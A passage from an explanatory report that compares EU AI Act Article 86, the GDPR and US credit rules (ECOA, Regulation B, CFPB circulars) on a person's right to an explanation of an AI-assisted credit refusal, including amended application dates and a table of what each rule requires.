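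Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right can apply even when a person made the final choice. The right covers most Annex III uses, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR. AlgoSoc argues that this overlap may limit the article's practical effect. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, maintains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

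The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act.

| Article | Annex III uses, such as credit assessment | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (information for deployers) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 (human oversight) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 (explanation for the person affected) | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

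The date for Article 86 is less straightforward than it looks. The amendment did not postpone the article, so it took effect on the Act's general starting date, which EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. In addition, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

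Together, these provisions seem to let a private lender keep using its present system after December 2027 without ever owing an Article 86 explanation, as long as it makes no major changes to the system. A court might interpret them differently. For now, someone in CK's position has a much clearer claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons, at least on request. Stating that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, a standard close to the CJEU's.

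The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars applying this duty to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. According to a legal analysis published by JD Supra, lenders must understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, even if they bought the models from another company. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from its sample form if none of them accurately described the cause of the refusal. For example, a lender whose model had relied on an applicant's shopping habits could not just tick "insufficient income".

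The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in employment decisions. The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself, and warns that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. An applicant given a false reason could therefore still argue that the lender broke the law, but could no longer cite the circulars as the regulator's current view.

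### How much of a full explanation the law requires

None of these rules requires all four parts of an explanation: why the system chose one option over another, the value weights, the negative factors and the dependencies between decisions. What-if answers under the GDPR come closest to covering the first part. The table compares the rules on the other three parts and on faithfulness.

| Rule | Value weights | Negative factors | Dependencies | Faithfulness |
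|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the CK ruling | Only if needed to explain the result | Not specified | Not specified | Must describe the procedure actually applied |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Users must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Must be "clear and meaningful" |
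| US credit rules | Not required | Not required | Only if a main reason | Reasons must be accurate |

The negative factors in the last row are the points in the applicant's favour, because they count against the chosen action, which is the refusal. A lender can cite her low income and short credit history without mentioning her 12 years in the same job.

A loan refusal could depend on earlier decisions, for instance if the lender had already reached its limit for loans in one district. An American lender would have to disclose that if it was a main reason for the refusal. No rule obliges a company to search for dependencies that its system did not detect, such as the clash with the vaccine order. The supplier purchase would probably fall outside all these rules, because the rejected supplier is a company, ordinary purchasing is not an Annex III use and nobody applied for credit.

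The GDPR and the American rules both require a true explanation, but neither makes a company test its explanation before giving it. Usually an explanation is tested only after somebody suspects an error. CK had reason to suspect one because the good score she received contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a low score with the same sentence about equal weighting, the explanation could have been just as false, but nothing in it would have given her reason to doubt it.
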